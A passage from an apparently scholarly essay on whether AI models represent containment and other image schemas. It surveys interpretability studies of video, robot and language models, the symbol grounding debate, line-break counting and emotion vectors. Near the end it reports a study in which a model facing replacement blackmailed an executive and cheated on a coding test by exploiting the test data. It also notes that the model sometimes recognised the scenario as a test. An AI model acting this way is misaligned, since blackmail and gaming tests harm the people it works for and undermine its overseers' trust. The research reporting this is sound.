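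A feature for an image schema such as containment could therefore exist and pass a steering test without organising the model's ordinary reasoning. Li and colleagues imagined a world model that the rest of the network does not use at all. Here the network appears to use the information, but gives it less weight than people do.

### Colour without sight

Chlapanis and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Mostafa Abdou and others, which found that language models recover aspects of the structure of perceived colour from text alone. Descriptions of sunsets, paint and ripening fruit could teach a model that orange lies between red and yellow. This would be a second-order match with perceived colour, meaning that the relations between colours match even though nothing in the model looks orange.

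People born blind also learn about colour from what others say. Xu and colleagues summarise earlier studies in which people born blind understood and responded to colour concepts much as sighted people do. They add that this research has mostly covered narrow sets of words, such as colour terms, so it is uncertain how far the result extends to other words.

The result shows that a person can learn through language about a sense she lacks. It doesn't show that language could supply all of her knowledge, because she can connect words to touch, hearing, movement and internal sensations. For example, she can feel that paint covers a wall and that the sun warms one side of her face. Xu and colleagues point out that what people know by touch correlates with what they know by sight, which makes it hard to say how much of her knowledge came through language.

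Containment also differs from colour because blind people still have plenty of bodily experience of containers, such as reaching into a purse, feeling its edge and taking out a coin. No group of people has grown up without any such experience, so language models come closest to showing what language alone can teach about containment, although they need far more language than anyone hears or reads in a lifetime.

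### A ball in a moving box

Video can show one thing going into another, so video models might be expected to learn containment more easily than text-only models. Researchers often test video models as psychologists test infants, by showing them an impossible event. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) describes a test in which a ball rolls behind a screen and, in one of two videos, never reappears. The model predicts a representation of the next frames, and the distance between its prediction and what actually follows measures its surprise. If the model has learned that objects persist, this distance should be larger for the impossible video.

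Surprise is an indirect measure, since it doesn't identify what the model expected. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, instead examined the model's predictions for the hidden region. They worked mainly with V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta. Its encoder turns video into activations, and its predictor fills in the activations for regions that the encoder hasn't seen.

They made pairs of simple animated scenes that were identical except in the hidden region, where a ball was present in one and absent in the other. Let *z*₁ be the encoder's activations for the region with the ball, *z*₀ those for the region without it, and *ẑ* the predictor's guess. Their measure is

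e = (‖*ẑ* − *z*₀‖ − ‖*ẑ* − *z*₁‖) / ‖*z*₁ − *z*₀‖.

The value *e* is positive when the guess is closer to the scene with the ball. For a moving ball, the middle-sized model's guess was closer to that scene in 92% of cases when the ball disappeared, and in none about a quarter of a second later. *e* fell only slightly, from 0.014 to −0.030, and stayed above the −0.094 found when there had never been a ball. The predictor therefore kept a little information about the ball, but not enough to bring its guess closer to the right scene.

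The closed-box results are more relevant to containment. A box closed over the ball and moved away with it. For the next 3.5 seconds, a probe on the encoder's activations for the box still identified whether it held the ball in 91% to 100% of cases. Half a second after the box closed, the same probe found the ball in only 2% of the predictor's predictions, and later in none. The encoder processes the whole clip at once, including the frames in which the ball went in, so its result isn't quite memory. But the predictor had access to the same activations and barely used them.

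Cosmos, a video model from Nvidia that predicts the next piece of a video, did better when the box stood still. It predicted the ball in 97% of scenes after about one second and 87% after two. When the box moved, these figures fell to 53% and 23%. Xie and Alanwar compared these scenes with ones in which the ball left the picture just as the box closed, so a general tendency to predict a ball somewhere couldn't raise the scores. Cosmos seems to have learned that hidden things stay where they are, which is a different rule from contents moving with their container. According to the studies that Mandler and Pagán Cánovas collected, infants know the second rule at about three months.

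After only 3,000 training steps on artificial scenes with boxes, V-JEPA 2's predictor predicted the ball in every scene where the box contained one, and almost never predicted one in a box that had been empty. The tests used the same animation program as the training, but the model still scored 85% to 97% with real video as the background. It may have learned something cruder than containment, because when a ball merely passed out of view and later frames showed that it was gone, the retrained predictor kept predicting it for over a second in most scenes.

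The training also raised the model's score on IntPhys, a surprise-based benchmark, from 84.2% to 93.3%. Similar training without any containment task raised it to about 94%, so a high score is not evidence that a model has learned about containers.

Xie and Alanwar added a coin to videos of a real open palm that then closed. They trained a predictor on clips in which the hand either held the coin or never had it. The predictor then also forecast a coin when someone had taken it away before the hand closed. It had learned the shortcut that a hand seen with a coin will later reveal one. The model distinguished these cases only after the researchers retrained the encoder as well and included clips in which the coin was taken away. The distinction was clear on a dozen new events but only partial on 39 events from a collection of filmed magic tricks.

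Visual training was not enough to give these models a working containment schema. The evidence covers only a few models and mostly involves simple drawings. The versions of V-JEPA 2 that also learn from a robot's actions might behave differently.

### Two rulers for distance

Robots have to get spatial relations right to act. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) examines MolmoBot, an open model that controls a robot arm. One part of the model processes camera images and a written instruction. Another, the action expert, receives readings from the arm's joints and produces movements.

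In the part of the network that processes images, three dimensions were enough to recover the position of the gripper (R² = 0.92) or of the target object (R² = 0.75). Moving either one shifted the activations by a corresponding amount, so the activations are something like a scale model of the workspace.

The model seems to encode distance to the target twice, once for near distances and once for far ones. An arm can be off by several centimetres while it approaches, but only by about one when it grasps. The researchers trained one probe on distances below 15 centimetres and another on distances from 15 to 70. When they erased 32 directions that the far probe relied on, its R² fell from 0.84 to nearly zero, while the near probe still reached 0.71. Erasing the near probe's directions had the opposite effect.

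The two probe directions were nearly at right angles, with a cosine of 0.04. This is weaker evidence for two codes than it seems, because two copies of the same probe trained on different halves of the data had a cosine of only about 0.18. The erasure results are better evidence. The researchers suggest that one direction isn't precise enough to cover both ranges. Another possible cause is that a target close to the gripper looks different in the camera images, so the model may recognise it from different visual cues.

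The model also had a direction for contact, one of the conceptual primitives. A probe identified contact between gripper and object with 91.3% accuracy. During normal movements, the probe could have relied on timing, because contact always comes at the same stage of the task. The researchers therefore moved the object into the gripper too early, or out of it during a grasp, and the probe still performed well above chance.

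The body's influence is clearest in how MolmoBot's action expert represents wrist rotation. The wrist can't complete a full turn, and its angles lie along an open curve in the activations instead of the circle that would be natural for rotation. The ends of the curve are far apart, although the wrist positions they represent are only 14 degrees apart. When the researchers overrode the limit in simulation and turned the wrist all the way round, the camera images were the same as at the start, but the action expert's activation was different.

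When the researchers edited this code by changing the activations as if the wrist had turned one way, the arm unexpectedly turned the other way, apparently to correct the error. When they maintained the edit, the wrist turned back by at least as much as the edit had specified. The representation therefore works as an estimate of where the wrist is, which the model compares with where it should be, and not as a command to move. This is stronger evidence that the model uses the representation than making a language model write "above" more often, because the edit had effects that the researchers had not built into it.

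### Whether the codes differ in kind

The robot model's representations have much the same mathematical form as those in text-only models. Both use directions, small subspaces and curves, which researchers can read and change with the same tools. Language models represent months as a circle and MolmoBot represents wrist angles as an open curve, but neither shape requires a special kind of network.

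The shapes in these systems differ in where they come from and what they represent. Karkada and colleagues could derive the circle of months from word statistics, whereas MolmoBot's curve follows from a joint that stops at 172.8 degrees in each direction. Tehenan and colleagues' vectors distinguish "left" from "right" without specifying how far, while MolmoBot's activations encode distance in centimetres. An error in what a robot encodes can make it miss the object, but a text-only model gets no such physical feedback.

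Similar patterns appeared in two other robot models when the researchers used recordings from real robots, although the match was weakest for the wrist. Models like these usually start from networks already trained on images and text from the internet, so they aren't independent of language models or of each other. A fairer comparison would train the same design twice, once on written descriptions of the robot's scenes and once on the images and movements.

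That comparison should include containers. MolmoBot encodes contact and position, which may be ingredients of containment, but the study did not test whether the model represents one object as inside another. The only study here that tested containers used models that could see but not act.

### The symbol grounding problem

Even if a network matched a person perfectly, its states might not be about containers. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised this issue in 1990 as the symbol grounding problem. A system that only relates symbols to other symbols resembles someone looking up a word in a foreign dictionary and finding more foreign words. Trott observes in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 1)* that text-only language models come close to this case because they define each word by the words that occur near it.

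Three positions on grounding give different answers to whether a text-only network could have an image schema.

### Bodily origin as part of the schema

Lakoff and Johnson's position leads to this argument:

1. An image schema is a structure that belongs to the systems for sensing and moving, or makes use of them.
2. A text-only network has no such systems.
3. So a text-only network has no image schemas.

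Trott describes a parallel argument about understanding. If people understand language by simulating what it would be like to see or do what the words describe, and if understanding requires this simulation, then no experiment is needed to reject the claim that language models understand.

The second premise holds even if text gives a model a sort of environment, because reading and writing are not sensing or moving in Lakoff and Johnson's sense. The dispute is over the first premise, and *Conceptual coherence for concrete categories* gives a reason to accept it. People behave consistently across many tasks because bodily experience gives their concepts a stable core, whereas a language model's representation of a word depends on the surrounding text. Xu and colleagues' results for movement are at least compatible with this.

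The best objection to the premise is that it confuses how people acquire a schema with what the schema is. The argument implies that a network would lack the schema even if it passed all five tests, but doesn't specify anything the network couldn't do.

If a pattern without a bodily history explains the same reasoning that image schemas were introduced to explain, then bodily history is part of how people acquired their schemas, not part of what defines a schema. Those who consider a bodily origin essential can answer that origin matters for some things. For example, a mark the wind made in the sand isn't a footprint, even if it has exactly the right shape. But origin matters there because a footprint is interesting as evidence that someone walked by, and linguists introduced image schemas to explain how people reason, not as evidence of their past.

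### Relational structure as enough

On the second position, the pattern itself is what counts:

1. The content of a concept consists in its relations to other concepts and in the inferences it supports.
2. A network can learn from text a state with the same relations and inferences as human containment.
3. So such a network can have the containment schema.

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that language models capture important aspects of meaning through the roles their internal states play. The colour results fit this view well, since relations between colour words preserve some of the structure of colour.

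The same structure can fit different things. If "left" and "right" are swapped throughout the description of the scene with a cup, a lamp and a table, their vectors are still opposite each other and at right angles to "above", so the geometry doesn't determine which vector represents left. A robot could settle this by moving its arm, but a text-only model can only use more text.

Containment has no mirror image of this kind, because a purse can directly hold many coins, while a coin is directly in only one purse. But coins in purses in drawers can form the same tree as dogs among mammals among animals. To tell the two apart, the structure has to include other facts, such as that someone can take a coin out of a purse and that the coin moves when the purse does. Defenders can reply that fewer alternatives fit as more of these facts are added. This is plausible, but it makes the second premise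 harder to satisfy, because the network must then match people across many connected concepts. Chlapanis and colleagues' correlation of 0.37 is discouraging here, although it concerns free associations with abstract words, and inferences about boxes might match better.

### Grounding borrowed from writers

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, hold that language models get round the grounding problem without solving it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

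1. Words have grounded meaning only for those who connect them to the world themselves, through perception and action, reliable causal links, and taking part in a community where people answer for what they claim.
2. Writers have such connections, and since they describe a shared world, their texts contain patterns that mirror it.
3. A language model learns these patterns, but has no connection of its own to the world.
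4. So its apparent grasp of meaning derives from the writers, and readers complete it by interpreting the output.

They express this as two routes from a person's situation *h* to claims about the world. On the human route, the person consults and interprets texts, which yields a set of supported claims, P_human(*h*). On the other, she prompts a model and interprets its answer, which yields P_AI(*h*). The model's answer is sound if

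P_AI(*h*) ⊆ P_human(*h*),

meaning that it adds nothing the human route doesn't support. If a text supports "the coin is in the purse" and "the coin is in the drawer", a model that gives either answer is sound, and one that adds "the purse is in the coin" isn't. People also have a direct arrow from their situation to the world, which stands for experience. The model has no such arrow.

The diagram clarifies the position but doesn't prove it, because the missing arrow is one of the assumptions. A model could reason correctly about every container ever described, and the arrow would still be missing. Success on the five tests therefore couldn't count against the conclusion, which is about where the model's competence comes from rather than how good it is.

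Floridi and colleagues use the same reasoning against the view that relational structure is enough. They accept that models have systematic relations between their states, but argue that the corresponding relations in people are grounded in experience and social practice. Dimitri Mollo and Raphaël Millière propose that feedback from people, or internal states that track the world, might let a model's words refer to things. Floridi and colleagues reply that any such tracking still depends on the grounding in the training text.

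Floridi and colleagues extend the argument to models with cameras and to robots. They argue that an image file is a representation people made with a device, so a model that links "cup" to pixels has linked one representation to another. They also cite experiments on whether models that process images simulate what they read, as people are thought to do. *Do Multimodal Large Language Models and Humans Ground Language Similarly?* adapted tests of human simulation in four pre-registered studies. According to Floridi and colleagues, the models responded to some visual features but differed from people on the orientation of objects and the actions those objects allow.

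The most serious objection to this extension is that the argument would rule out people too. A brain receives signals from the optic nerve, and these are no more the cup itself than pixels are. Floridi and colleagues answer that people experience the world while a robot only processes representations. But that answer makes conscious experience a requirement, so causal contact, which they had listed as a kind of grounding, is no longer enough. MolmoBot's code for the wrist is hard to describe as borrowed from writers, because its shape follows from a joint limit that the model received as a sensor reading.

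The argument is more convincing for text-only models, whose information about purses does come from people who have handled them. But people also rely on others' experience. Someone who has never been to Paris can know that it is the capital of France, and a person blind from birth can know that ripe tomatoes are red. Floridi and colleagues allow for this, because such people can be asked to justify what they say and belong to a community whose other members have the direct connection. They also discuss the philosopher Guy Dove, who argues that human knowledge of meaning is only partly grounded in the senses and movement, and depends on language for the rest. Dove accepts that people build this on a bodily foundation that language models lack. A concept such as inflation may depend on that foundation only indirectly, but the concept of a coin in a purse depends on it much more directly, and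 a text-only model has to get all of it from what people have written.

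## How a model represents its position in its own text

A text-only model deals directly with one spatial arrangement, the layout of text. Many documents, such as old emails, court rulings and program code, have lines of a fixed maximum width. Someone typing such a document can see when the next word won't fit. A language model receives only a sequence of tokens, without an image of the page or the length of each token, yet it often breaks the line in the right place.

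In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, represents its position in text. They wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the line breaks well at every width.

### Whether the next word fits

In one prompt from Gurnee and colleagues, lines are limited to 50 characters, but the text doesn't mention this, so the limit has to be inferred from earlier lines. The unfinished third line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42 characters. The first line has 49, and adding a space and the next word, "the", would have brought it to 53, so the limit must be between 49 and 52. The researchers didn't establish whether the model reasons this precisely or just goes by the lengths of earlier lines.

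If the line limit is 50 characters and 42 are already used, 8 are left. The next word should be "aluminum", which needs 10 characters, including the space before it and the full stop after it. Since 8 − 10 is negative, the model correctly breaks the line. If the atomic number is changed to 50, the next word is "tin", which needs 5 characters. Since 8 − 5 is positive, the model writes "tin" on the same line.

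To predict a line break, the model needs the number of characters used in the line, the line width and the length of the next word. Attention heads in the first layers estimate the characters used. Roughly, they multiply the number of tokens since the last line break by four, the typical length of a token, and then correct for unusually long or short tokens. Each head does this over a different stretch of the line. Five heads in the first layer together gave an estimate with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers raised it to 0.97. A partly different set of heads computes the line width, which the model represents at the line breaks.

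### A curve instead of a number line

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's activations for each count of characters used, from 1 to 150. The averages lay along a twisting curve, and it took six dimensions to capture 95% of their variation, even though a linear probe, which uses a single direction, could predict the count with an R² of 0.985. Ten sparse features, from a method related to sparse autoencoders, divide the curve into overlapping ranges. At the word "called", for instance, one feature for 35 to 55 characters and another for 45 to 65 are both active.

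The curve is useful because an attention head computes its score by multiplying a query by a key. If the character count and the line width were represented as plain numbers, the score would be their product. With 42 characters used, a width of 50 would give 2,100 and a width of 100 would give 4,200, so the score would be higher when the limit is further away.

A circle avoids this problem. As a simplified version of the model's curve, place a count of *i* characters at an angle of 2*i* degrees and a width of *w* at 2*w* degrees. A head can rotate the counts by the equivalent of *d* characters before it compares them with the widths:

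score = cos(2° × (i + d − w)).

The score is highest when *d* characters remain on the line (*i* = *w* − *d*). With *d* = 8, the score is 1 after 42 characters of a 50-character line and after 92 characters of a 100-character line, but −0.17 after 42 characters of a 100-character line. One head can therefore detect an approaching limit at any line width.

A plain circle is not very precise, though, because the score five characters earlier would still be 0.98. Suppose the curve has two more dimensions in which it goes round five times as fast, and the score is the average of the two cosines. The score five characters earlier would then drop to 0.81, but there would be a false resemblance further away. The score falls to −0.10 at a distance of 18 characters, then climbs back to 0.65 at 36. Gurnee and colleagues found a fainter version of this rebound in the model and call it "ringing".

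They also found attention heads that perform the rotation, the alignment that Cowley and colleagues cited when discussing metaphors. Before the rotation, the directions for counts and widths have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. In the space where one of these "boundary heads" compares them, the similarity is close to 1, and each count lines up with a slightly larger width. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern. One boundary head alone can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so the model combines several heads with different offsets.

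Near the end of the network, the model represents the number of characters remaining in the line and the length of the next word in almost perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary distinguished places where a line should break from other places with an AUC of 0.91 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Some errors occurred because the model predicted the wrong next word.

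### Changing the count

To test whether the model uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues erased the subspace that contains it. This greatly worsened predictions where the next token was a line break and had little effect elsewhere. In the aluminum prompt, they also subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for another count. Changing only the six dimensions changed whether the model broke the line. Similar interventions on the representation of the characters remaining also worked.

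A third experiment changed the text instead of the activations. In a diff, which lists changes to a computer file, the symbols "@@" can mark a point on a line from which it makes sense to start counting again. Some heads that normally attend to the previous line break attend to "@@" instead. When Gurnee and colleagues inserted these symbols into the aluminum prompt without changing the line's length, the heads attended to them there too, and the model no longer reliably predicted the break. Most of the 180 two-character insertions tested had only a moderate effect. The few that badly disrupted the prediction came mostly from code, and the heads tended to attend to them as well. The researchers compare this to a visual illusion in which a misleading cue makes a line look longer or shorter than it is.

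The experiment that replaced one count with another used a single prompt, but together the three experiments make a strong case. This model is also probably not the only one with such a count. An independent replication, T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), looked for it in several open models, using text wrapped at 150 characters.

| Model | Line breaks predicted | Best probe R² | Variation in three dimensions |
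| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-9B | 78% | 0.87 | 94% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63% | 0.85 | 95% |
| Pythia-410m | 64% | 0.72 | 97% |
| GPT-2 | 12–20%, depending on size | 0.36 | 79% |

Pythia-410m did far better than the largest GPT-2 despite being smaller, and T-Tech suspects the training data made the difference. Pythia learned only from text, so this ability doesn't require images. The replication included no interventions. Every line also had the same maximum width, so the replication can't show whether these models represent width separately.

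### Place cells and boundary cells

Gurnee and colleagues compare the model's features to two kinds of cell in the brains of mice. A place cell is active when the animal is at a particular location, much as a count feature is active over one stretch of a line. A boundary cell is active at a particular distance from a wall, like the features for characters remaining. The model's features also cover wider ranges at higher counts, much as animals perceive larger numbers less precisely.

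The model's features do resemble the cells neuroscientists record, but the resemblance is weak evidence of a shared origin. Any estimate that adds up many uncertain lengths will probably get less precise as the total grows. The recordings also come from individual cells, whereas the model's features come from a method that has to break a continuous curve into pieces. Gurnee and colleagues found very similar ranges with feature dictionaries of different sizes, so the division isn't arbitrary, but the method may still be the reason there are separate pieces at all. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the analogies are imperfect.

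The shape of the curve is not evidence of bodily experience either. Karkada and colleagues derived both the circle of months and a rippled open curve for sequences with two ends, such as years, from word statistics. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the argument to other symmetries and uses it to explain the circle of fifths in representations of musical chords and a sphere in representations of stars and other celestial objects.

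But word statistics alone can't explain how the model represents the number of characters so far in a line. "March" and "April" are words that occur near other words, but no word means "42 characters into this line", so the model has to compute the position from the text each time.

### A path with an end but no outside

The line count does well on two of the five tests for an image schema, decoding and dependence. The decoding result is more informative than Tehenan and colleagues' perfect score for "above", because no word in the prompt states the count. The interventions show that the output depends on the count.

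Some representations of position in a text fail the test of dependence. In *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models*, Zhang and Marin-Llobet (2026) wrote documents that switched between English and German every three sentences. In ten models, probes identified the number of sentences since the last switch with 84% to 96% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. Shifting the activations towards another number changed the probe's output as intended in 94% of cases. Yet one such shift, from one sentence to two, had no consistent effect on whether the model predicted English or German next. In half of the models, its effect was no larger than that of an equally large shift in the representation of the topic. They changed the activations at only one layer, so later layers might have recovered the true number from earlier tokens.

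The model uses its count of the characters in a line to work out whether a word will fit and to help predict the first word of the next line. It has features for how much space was left when a line ended early, and a word short enough to fit in that space would have gone on the line above. If a line ends with eight characters to spare, the next word must have at least eight letters, as "aluminum" does.

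These inferences, though, are about a path and its end rather than containment. A line has a start, a current position and a limit, so it resembles the source-path-goal schema. Its inside and outside are harder to identify. No line in the wrapped texts goes past the limit, so the model never has to represent a position beyond it. A word that doesn't fit goes onto the next line, which is another container of the same kind. The experiments also don't test nesting, such as whether the model infers that a word in a line is also in the paragraph that contains the line.

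The closest link to containment is that the model decides whether "aluminum" fits, which resembles what infants know about wide objects and narrow containers. But one would also compare two lengths to decide whether a plank reaches across a stream, which doesn't involve containment.

### How far the mechanism extends

There is good evidence that the mechanism generalizes within text layout. The same boundary heads work for different widths and for other separators, such as vertical bars. The "@@" illusion also affected the model's answers when Gurnee and colleagues asked it which of two pieces of text was shorter, so the count probably affects more than line breaks. They also found similar curves for row and column numbers in tables, but a similar shape doesn't mean the model uses the same directions or heads.

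They didn't test whether the model reuses its estimate of the space left on a line for more abstract problems, such as deciding if a purchase fits a budget. Studies of numbers give mixed evidence on whether to expect such reuse. According to *Beyond the Readout* (2026), one model's internal representation of a number behaves the same way in addition and subtraction, and in text and images. But copying the relevant activations from one condition to another reproduced only 45.5% of the effect on average, so the representations play the same role but don't have the same coordinates.

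*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) found less sharing when a model compared lengths such as 3 metres and 250 centimetres. Interventions worked better on two separate differences, one between the numbers and one between the units, than on an overall length for each item, which suggests that the model doesn't convert both lengths to a common scale. If a model has no single scale even for lengths, characters and money may not share one either.

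### Structure without a human name

All the tests so far start from a human concept and look for it in the model. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, argue that this search could miss structure for which people have no concept. If M is the set of distinctions that a model represents and uses, and H is the part that people can adequately interpret, they are interested in what remains:

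X = M \ H.

Pierucci and colleagues give a mathematical reason to think that X might not be empty. A network with N possible internal states has 2^N ways to divide them into two groups, far more than anyone could describe briefly. But most of these divisions are arbitrary and have nothing to do with how the network works. The argument therefore shows only that such structure is possible, and they accept that whether training produces any is an empirical question.

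The better argument for starting with features is that probes are biased toward distinctions people already have, because people must supply the labels. In the line-break study, Gurnee and colleagues first tried probes and patching without looking at the features and made little progress, partly because they were looking for the wrong quantities. They then found dozens of features that seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and the differences only became clear when they plotted the features' activity against character counts. T-Tech likewise found that automatic labels often missed a feature's role in tracking position, so searching the labels would have been misleading, as with Gemma's "container" feature.

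However, the researchers eventually found that the features represent something easy to describe, the number of characters since the last line break. Pierucci and colleagues propose that a candidate for non-human structure should be reproducible, that interventions on it should have specific effects, and that human descriptions of it should remain weak or unstable. The count features could have met all three criteria until someone made the right plot. Failing to find a description is poor evidence that none exists, and the examples of non-human structure in *Xeno-Interpretability* are all hypothetical.

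A search for containment could go wrong because a model might not separate being in a purse from fitting on a line or staying within a budget in the way that people do. It could have one relation that covers parts of all three, and a probe trained only on purses would capture this relation badly. Researchers could instead start with the features that track how many characters remain on a line, and record everything else that activates them before deciding what to call them. If text about a nearly full suitcase or a nearly exhausted budget also activated these features, and changing them altered the model's answers about both, the line-break mechanism would be part of something much closer to an image schema.

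## What models' representations of their own states are built from

People describe their minds largely in terms of space. They say that a thought is in their head or at the back of their mind, that they feel low after bad news, or that they bottled up their anger until it came out. These phrases apply containment and up/down to the mind, which has no visible inside and no height.

Language models use the same phrases when asked about their own states. This is weak evidence by itself, because the phrases are common in their training text. A model might have learned only the words, or it might have learned the structure too, so that whatever represents a low shelf also helps to represent a low mood. The words might also fit something about the state itself, since activations do have shapes, such as the curve Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to count characters.

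### A feature for being trapped

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to study Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They asked it questions such as "How do you feel?" and "What's going on in your head?" and recorded which features were most active. They excluded features that were also active when they asked "What is the weather today?"

Their list of twelve features includes ones for ghosts, souls and angels, for artificial intelligence that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity, for people who insincerely answer "I'm fine", and for fictional characters who realise they are fictional. One feature is about containment, and its description mentions entrapment and "being trapped or confined within something like a bottle or frame".

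Like the label of Gemma-2B's "container" feature, the description names a topic rather than a relation, so it doesn't show that the model represents itself as a mind shut in a box. To represent itself as contained, the model would also have to bind itself to the role of the contents and something else to the role of the container.

The wording of the questions may also have activated the feature. "What's going on in your head?" contains a containment metaphor and the question about the weather doesn't, so the filter would not have removed an effect of that phrase. The other features on the list suggest stories as another source. Many stories about ghosts, genies and artificial minds are about confinement, and a character who breaks the fourth wall steps out of the story. A model about to describe an artificial mind could activate all of these features together. Templeton and colleagues think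 that the model's representation of its assistant persona draws on common tropes about AI. They add that features for emotions might be active simply because the model is about to write that it has no emotions. Similarly, a feature for confinement could help it write that it isn't trapped.

Being trapped is also more than being contained. A coin in a purse is contained but not trapped, because it isn't trying to get out. In Mandler and Pagán Cánovas's terms, entrapment is a schematic integration that adds a blocked force to the spatial pattern.

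Templeton and colleagues did intervene on a different feature, which represents dialogue and assistants. When they set it to minus two times its maximum, the model answered "Who are you?" by claiming to be a person. That feature therefore affects how the model describes itself. They write that it remains unclear how the model uses the twelve others. A comparable test of the confinement feature would suppress it and then ask the model where it runs and whether it can leave a conversation. If the answers changed only in words like "trapped", the feature would supply only vocabulary.

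### Vectors for 171 emotions

More recent work concerns feelings, which people often describe as up or down. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for representations of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025. They built a vector for each emotion in four steps:

1. The model wrote 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, such as "calm", "desperate" and "nostalgic". In each story, a character feels that emotion.
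2. The researchers averaged the activations over each story, starting at the 50th token, and then over all the stories for one emotion.
3. They subtracted the average over all the emotions, which cancels whatever the stories have in common.
4. They removed the directions along which activations vary most in emotionally neutral text.

The vectors respond to more than emotion words. In one prompt, a user writes that he feels great because Tylenol has taken away his pain, and asks for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to a dangerous 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active in late layers, although the user sounded just as cheerful.

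The main axis of variation runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism, and accounts for 26% of the variation among the vectors. The second axis accounts for 15% and separates serene states from agitated ones. Psychologists call these two dimensions valence (how pleasant a feeling is) and arousal (how intense it is). For 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, positions on the axes correlated with the ratings at 0.81 for valence and 0.66 for arousal. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising, since they expect a simple embedding program to find similar structure in the same stories, or even in the emotion words alone.

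The vectors also affect what the model does. In one test, the model played an email assistant that learns it will soon be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. The researchers used an early version of the model because the final one recognised the situation as a test so often that it didn't blackmail anyone. In another test, the model had to write code that added up long lists of numbers faster than any honest method allowed, so it could pass only by exploiting a regularity in the test lists. The table shows how often the model blackmailed the executive or cheated on the code when the researchers added or subtracted a vector at the same modest strength.

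| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating on the code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

Effects this large in both directions are good evidence that the model uses these representations, but they don't show that it uses the two axes, valence and arousal. Steering towards "happy" and towards "sad" both reduced blackmail, so valence alone can't explain the effect. Adding arousal doesn't help much, because nervousness and desperation are both unpleasant and agitated, yet suppressing "nervous" made blackmail more common and suppressing "desperate" made it rarer. In the transcripts, the model expressed fewer moral doubts when the nervousness vector was suppressed. The effect depended on the particular emotion, and a position on two axes does little to identify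 which emotion that is.

Valence seems to matter more for preferences. Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and calculated an Elo score for each activity, as in chess rankings. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read an activity's description raised the activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, vectors that were more active for preferred activities also tended to raise scores more when added (r = 0.85).

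### Valence in other models

Claude's weights are not public, so others can't repeat these experiments on it. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) applied the method to two open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. The main axis again matched valence, with correlations of up to 0.76 and 0.83. In Gemma, valence was strong in early layers and collapsed towards the later ones, while in Apertus it was absent early and emerged around the middle.

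The result for arousal was less robust. Arousal's correlation with the second axis reached 0.45 when Gemma wrote the stories, but stayed below 0.21 in both models when Apertus wrote them. At least part of an arousal axis may therefore depend on how the author of the stories depicts intense feelings.

In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) avoided that problem by using Reddit comments that people had written and labelled. They asked Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B to name the emotion in each comment. For every pair of emotions, they trained a classifier on the activations and treated its accuracy as a distance, so emotions that were hard to tell apart counted as close. They drew a flat map from these distances. For the 17 emotions that people had also rated for valence and arousal, the map matched those ratings better than shuffled labels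 did in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral's 32.

The map was V-shaped, with neutral feelings near the point and pleasant and unpleasant ones along the arms. Many psychologists now favour this shape for people too, because strongly pleasant or unpleasant feelings also tend to be intense. A straight line from misery to joy would miss the states between them on the curve. But Choi and Weber find that straight lines are a good approximation over short distances.

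The emotions also differ in many ways that the two dimensions don't capture. On a measure of how many dimensions the distances fill, Gemma's 20 emotions scored about 17, and they would score 19 if every emotion were equally far from every other. The emotions are therefore mostly about equally far apart, with a modest tendency for the pleasant ones to lie together.

### The same vectors for anyone who speaks

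If a model had representations specific to its own states, we would expect it to have separate emotion vectors for the assistant. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for them in invented dialogues between a person and an AI assistant, in which each speaker had a randomly chosen emotion. They extracted four sets of vectors, covering each speaker's emotion during the person's turns and during the assistant's turns.

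The sets of vectors paired up by whether the emotion belonged to the current speaker or the other party. The vector for an angry assistant during its own turn was very similar to the one for an angry person during the person's turn. The vector for the other party's anger was nearly at right angles to both, whichever of the two was speaking. The vectors hardly changed when the researchers replaced the person and the assistant with "Person 1" and "Person 2". The researchers found no significant representations specific to the assistant. The vectors extracted from stories were also closest to the ones for the current speaker.

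The model thus seems to represent the assistant's fear with the vectors it uses for a frightened character in a story. This favours the view that the model inherited these representations from text, where writers constantly describe people's feelings and the behaviour that follows. The vectors for the speaker's emotions and those for the other party's point in different directions, but both sets have the same internal pattern, with fear close to anxiety and far from joy. This is another second-order isomorphism, and it involves no spatial domain.

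The vectors track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, rather than keeping a continuous record of anyone's mood. In a text with a calm friend and an anxious one, the "calm" vector became active again in later layers when "her" referred to the calm friend. This looks like the binding that models use to link boxes to their contents.

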